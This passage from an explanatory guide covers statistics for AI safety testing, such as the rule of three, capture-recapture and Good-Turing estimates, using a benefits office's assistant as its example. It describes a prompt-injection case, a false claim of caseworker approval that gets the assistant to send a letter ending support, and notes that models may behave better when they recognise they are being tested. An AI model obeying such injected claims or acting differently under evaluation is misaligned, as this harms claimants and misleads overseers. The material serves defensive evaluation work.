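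| Tries without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 75 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(For 20 tries the shortcut gives 15%, slightly more than the exact figure.)

A limit of 1% may not be reassuring, because it still allows up to 300 serious errors a year if the office decides 30,000 claims. The result in the first row is even less reassuring. After the software company changed the email tool, a false claim of approval failed in all 20 tries, but an attack that still worked one time in 20 would have about a 36% chance of failing all 20. A better reason for the office to trust the fix is that the tool now rejects any letter without a recorded approval.

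Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how well published safety tests detect rare failures. A widely used set of 520 harmful requests is large enough to be informative about a failure that occurs once in 100 tries, but a model that fails once in 1,000 tries would still get a perfect score 59% of the time. A tester would need almost 300,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000. Kaur concludes that clean results are good evidence about common harms, but that developers need other kinds of evidence about the rarest ones.

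### Tries like those made

The rule of three applies only to tries like the ones in the test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports that a small open model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, which puts the rate for such requests below about 4%. The same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe answers in 375 tries, or 9.3%. One program translated the requests and another judged the answers, with no native speaker to check them, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, applying the English limit to all six languages would probably have been wrong. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it tested only typed documents in the city's main language and relied on the result for handwritten forms.

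Tries also count for less when they resemble one another. If the 300 applications are really 12 applications with 25 small variations each, the results within each group will tend to agree. The usual correction is:

effective number of tries = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 25 and *ρ* = 0.1, the 300 tries give about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

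In an adaptive attack, an expert bases each message on the last reply. Kaur counts the whole attack as one try, even if the expert sends a hundred messages. The 20 conversations in the office's retest, of about fifteen emails each, therefore count as 20 tries, not 300.

Repeating the same text is still worthwhile, because a model can answer it differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from a small model with the majority verdict over 20 answers, and the two differed for about 7.5% of prompts. But in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a small number of the combinations of prompt and model accounted for most of the failures, and 81.7% produced none in three tries. The office should therefore try many different texts first, then repeat the ones that matter most.

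### Testing the testers

A clean result means more if the testers would have found a problem if one existed. To check this, the office can ask the software company for a second copy of the assistant with the approval check switched off, without telling the testers which copy is which.

Kaur uses invented figures to show how much difference this makes. Suppose a team would find a serious problem in 90% of unsafe systems and report one in 10% of acceptable systems. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.9 / 0.1). If the team would instead report a problem in 85% of acceptable systems, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15 / 0.1). The team finds problems in 90% of unsafe systems in both cases, so that rate alone does not show how strongly a clean result indicates that a system is acceptable.

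According to Kaur, AI developers routinely build models with known dangerous abilities for comparison, but almost none report how often their tests detect those abilities. Measuring this detection rate also has a weakness, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common.

### Capture-recapture

The rule of three is about how often a known kind of failure occurs. To estimate how many *scenarios* a search has missed, the office can use capture-recapture, a method from ecology. A biologist marks some fish, releases them and counts how many of the next catch have marks. Software engineers have used it since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects an inspection missed, treating each inspector's list as a catch, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026).

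Two teams at the benefits office do an FMEA of the same process without talking to each other. Team A finds 24 scenarios and team B finds 18, of which 12 are on both lists. Team B therefore found half of team A's scenarios. If it also found half of *all* the scenarios, the total is twice its 18:

24 × 18 / 12 = 36

Together the teams know of 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 scenarios, so about six are missing. The estimate is rough because the lists are short. A standard 95% interval for the total extends to about 43, so anywhere from none to 13 could be missing.

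The two hospital teams in Shebl and colleagues' experiment each listed about 50 failure modes, and 17 appeared on both lists. The same formula gives an estimated total of about 147, so the 83 they found together may be little more than half of what an FMEA could have revealed.

The result depends heavily on the overlap:

| What happened | Shared scenarios | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The teams worked separately | 12 | 36 |
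| They compared notes over lunch | 16 | 27 |
| The person comparing the lists overlooked three matches | 9 | 48 |
| One team did an FMEA and the other did red teaming | 3 | 144 |

Overlooked matches are a realistic problem, as the comparison of the two lists from the warfarin service showed.

In the last row, the overlap is small because an FMEA team looks for malfunctions and a red team looks for attacks. A scenario on one list is less likely than usual to be on the other, so the formula overestimates the total. The method therefore needs two teams that use the same technique.

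Even then, the estimate can be much too low, because some scenarios are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 60 scenarios, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of the 20 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 40 obscure ones. On average, each team finds 22 and they share about 17, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives a total of about 29. Together the teams know of about 27, so they would conclude that they had almost finished, even though more than half of the 60 were still undiscovered.

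This error also affects a comparison between FMEA and red teaming, where it acts in the opposite direction to the error from the small overlap, and the result doesn't show which is larger. Two FMEA teams also cannot estimate how many scenarios an FMEA would never reveal, such as the carer who is too afraid to apply.

### When the estimate can be trusted

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture where the true answer was known. It estimated how many actions an agent had taken by comparing several incomplete records. In the main experiment, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Another 23 runs had technical faults, mostly because the laptop running the experiment was slow or asleep. Counting these as failures lowers the rate to 90%.

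That result relied on comparing the logs with a different kind of record, the state of the system after the agent finished. With only two logs, which tended to lose entries in the same outages, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was hardly any wider than before and the output included no warning.

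Theodoro therefore recommends checking six conditions before relying on an estimate. They concern logs, but each has a rough equivalent for teams looking for harms:

| Condition for logs | Equivalent for two teams |
|---|---|
| No complete count is available | Nobody already has a full list |
| Records of the same action can be matched exactly | Someone compares causes, events and people affected, not just titles |
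| At least two logs list every action separately, and neither loses a whole batch together | Both teams cover every step, tool and group of people, and write each scenario separately |
| One record is of a different kind | The teams have different backgrounds |
| The actions missing from the other logs are as visible in that record as the rest | Scenarios that one team misses are no harder for the other team to find |
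| The interval allows for losing many entries at once | The office widens the range if a team skipped a whole topic |

The fourth row may seem to conflict with using the same technique. Two teams of software engineers would share blind spots, but two teams using different techniques would find few of the same scenarios. A reasonable compromise is to use one technique with different people, such as caseworkers on one team and appeals staff on the other. The fifth condition will probably never hold completely for harm scenarios, so the office should keep searching when the estimate is high but should not stop just because it is low.

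According to Theodoro, Daishiro Hirashima applies the method to security audits by language models in a 2026 preprint, treating each of several audit "lenses" as a separate catch to estimate how complete the audit of a web application is. If each lens directs the model towards different weaknesses, the estimated total number of weaknesses could be too high, as with FMEA and red teaming. That total could also be too low if the same model does all the auditing and misses the same weaknesses through every lens. Theodoro also cites a project that used several language models to count labelling errors. Its intervals were valid, but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

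### The chance of finding something new

The *Good-Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only one team and a long series of tests. The office sends the assistant 1,000 randomly chosen applications and sorts the failures into kinds. If 15 kinds occurred exactly once, the probability that the next application will reveal a new kind is about:

15 / 1,000 = 1.5%

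This is because one of the thousand applications, removed at random, can be treated as the next try. There is a 15 in 1,000 chance that its kind of failure did not occur in the other 999.

The estimate helps the office decide whether more testing is worthwhile. Another 200 applications should reveal about three new kinds of failure, or slightly fewer, because the chance of finding a new kind falls as the testers find more. But the estimate does not show how many kinds remain. A chance of 1.5% could come from 15 undiscovered kinds that each affect one application in 1,000, or from 1,500 that each affect one in 100,000. The estimate also does not measure severity, and it depends on how finely the testers divide failures into kinds.

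*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this idea to *fuzzing*, in which a program tests software by sending it huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme compares the tester to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and uses the rarest ones in the sample to estimate how many species are still unknown.

The calculation assumes that the next try comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones, which isn't true of an adaptive attacker. A red teamer who finds that a polite lie works will probably try ten more. Kinds that had occurred once then occur several times, so the estimate falls even though the red teamer hasn't tried any new kind of attack. A real attacker may then try something that was never in the mixture.

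The problem is not always serious. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, using a fuzzer that adapts to what it finds. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more testing. However, a fuzzer makes far more attempts than a red team can in two weeks, and Böhme was estimating what the same fuzzer would find next, not what a fraud group might do. The office should use the Good-Turing estimate for ordinary applications and randomly chosen attacks, but not for its red teamers' conversations.

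### Running the same search again

An automated attacker can take a different path each time, so one run shows only part of what it could find. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, GPT-4o-mini varied the most, using 98 distinct strategies in 100 runs, while two other models with the same randomness setting used 69 and 48. The software around the models moved them to the next stage when they got stuck, so they might have varied more or less without it.

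Automated reviewers vary too. Snyk, a security company, notes that a language model can give different results each time it reviews the same code, or stop after finding one example of a repeated flaw. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model check 110 faulty programs up to eight times each:

| | One reading | Eight readings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty programs flagged at least once | 10.7% | 30.0% |

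The eighth reading added almost two percentage points, so the model was still finding new faults. But the eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Twenty readings by three families of models flagged 48.2% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. More readings therefore create more work for the people who check the results.

Stopping because new runs add nothing can also be a mistake. Another model in Dong's study gained almost nothing from its eighth reading because it was mostly repeating its earlier verdicts, which had changed between readings for only 3 of the 110 faulty programs.

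A better test of a new finding is whether the existing safeguards would deal with it. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Who Tests the Testers?* to look for gaps in three sets of safety tests for agents. They turned each set into a short list of rules that prevented all the unsafe behaviour in its test cases, and gave those rules to an agent. A language model then wrote new cases for the same tools. The agent still acted unsafely in more than 20% of them, and testing more cases revealed more gaps. The share of unsafe cases measures how much a set of tests misses relative to the new cases. Chen and colleagues do not claim to measure absolute completeness, because the number of possible unsafe situations is unlimited.

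The office can do the same on paper by checking, for each new scenario, whether a safeguard already on the list would prevent the harm. If the email tool blocks twenty new wordings of a false approval, those wordings add nothing. But even one scenario that needs a new safeguard is a good reason to keep searching.

### A reviewer's checklist

None of these calculations can replace a review by someone who did not take part in the search. The reviewer could be a colleague from another department, as long as they have the authority to send the assessment back.

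| Item | What the assessment should contain | Reason to send it back |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the teams examined, and what they left out | It covers "the assistant" but not the caseworkers' workload |
| Participants | Each person's role, and which groups had nobody to speak for them | No claimant took part |
| Instructions | The exact text that each team received | It asked only about data leaks |
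| Tests | The number of different texts, tries and failures, and what counted as one try | It says only that "extensive testing found no problems" |
| Rejected scenarios | Each one, with the reason and who decided | The list is empty |
| Links | A test and a safeguard for each scenario, or an explanation of why there is none | A severe scenario has a safeguard that nobody has tested |

The row on tests requires very little information, but developers often omit it. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful cases and tries.

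Rejected scenarios deserve as much attention as accepted ones. Suppose a team dismissed the landlord's hidden text because "the email tool sends only approved letters". If the reviewer learns that this was never true, the team has to reconsider every scenario it rejected for the same reason. Finding those scenarios is almost impossible unless the team recorded why it rejected each one.

For the false claim of approval, the links could look like this:

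| Stage | Record |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A former partner claims that a caseworker has approved a letter ending a claimant's support |
| Test | The assistant sent the letter in four of 20 tries |
| Safeguard | The email tool requires a recorded approval |
| Retest | No letters in 20 tries, so the rate is probably below 14% |
| Still open | A caseworker could approve the letter without reading it |

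Some scenarios have no test. The office cannot measure in a laboratory whether a carer is too afraid to apply, but it can name the evidence it will collect after launch and set a date for reviewing it.

### What reopens the search

Bengio and colleagues describe risk management as a repeating cycle, and the office needs to decide in advance what will restart it. "We will review the assessment regularly" is too vague. A list of specific changes is better, with the work that each one requires:

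| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The provider replaces the language model | Every earlier attack, and the ordinary test cases |
| New tool or permission | The assistant can now change bank details | Data-flow diagram, threat modelling and red teaming |
| New user group | The office starts accepting applications from refugees in five languages | Scenario workshop with members of the group, and FMEA ratings for them |
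| New data or a new use for it | The fraud team asks for the log | Data-flow review |
| New safeguard | The company adds a filter | An FMEA row for the filter, and ordinary applications |
| New working conditions | The daily number of drafts rises from 80 to 100 | STPA |
| Unexpected harm | A complaint matches no scenario on the list | The technique that should have revealed it, with different people |

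The office may not notice the first change, because a provider can update a model without renaming it. The contract should require notice of updates. Someone could also run the same 50 test applications every month and compare the results with the previous month's.
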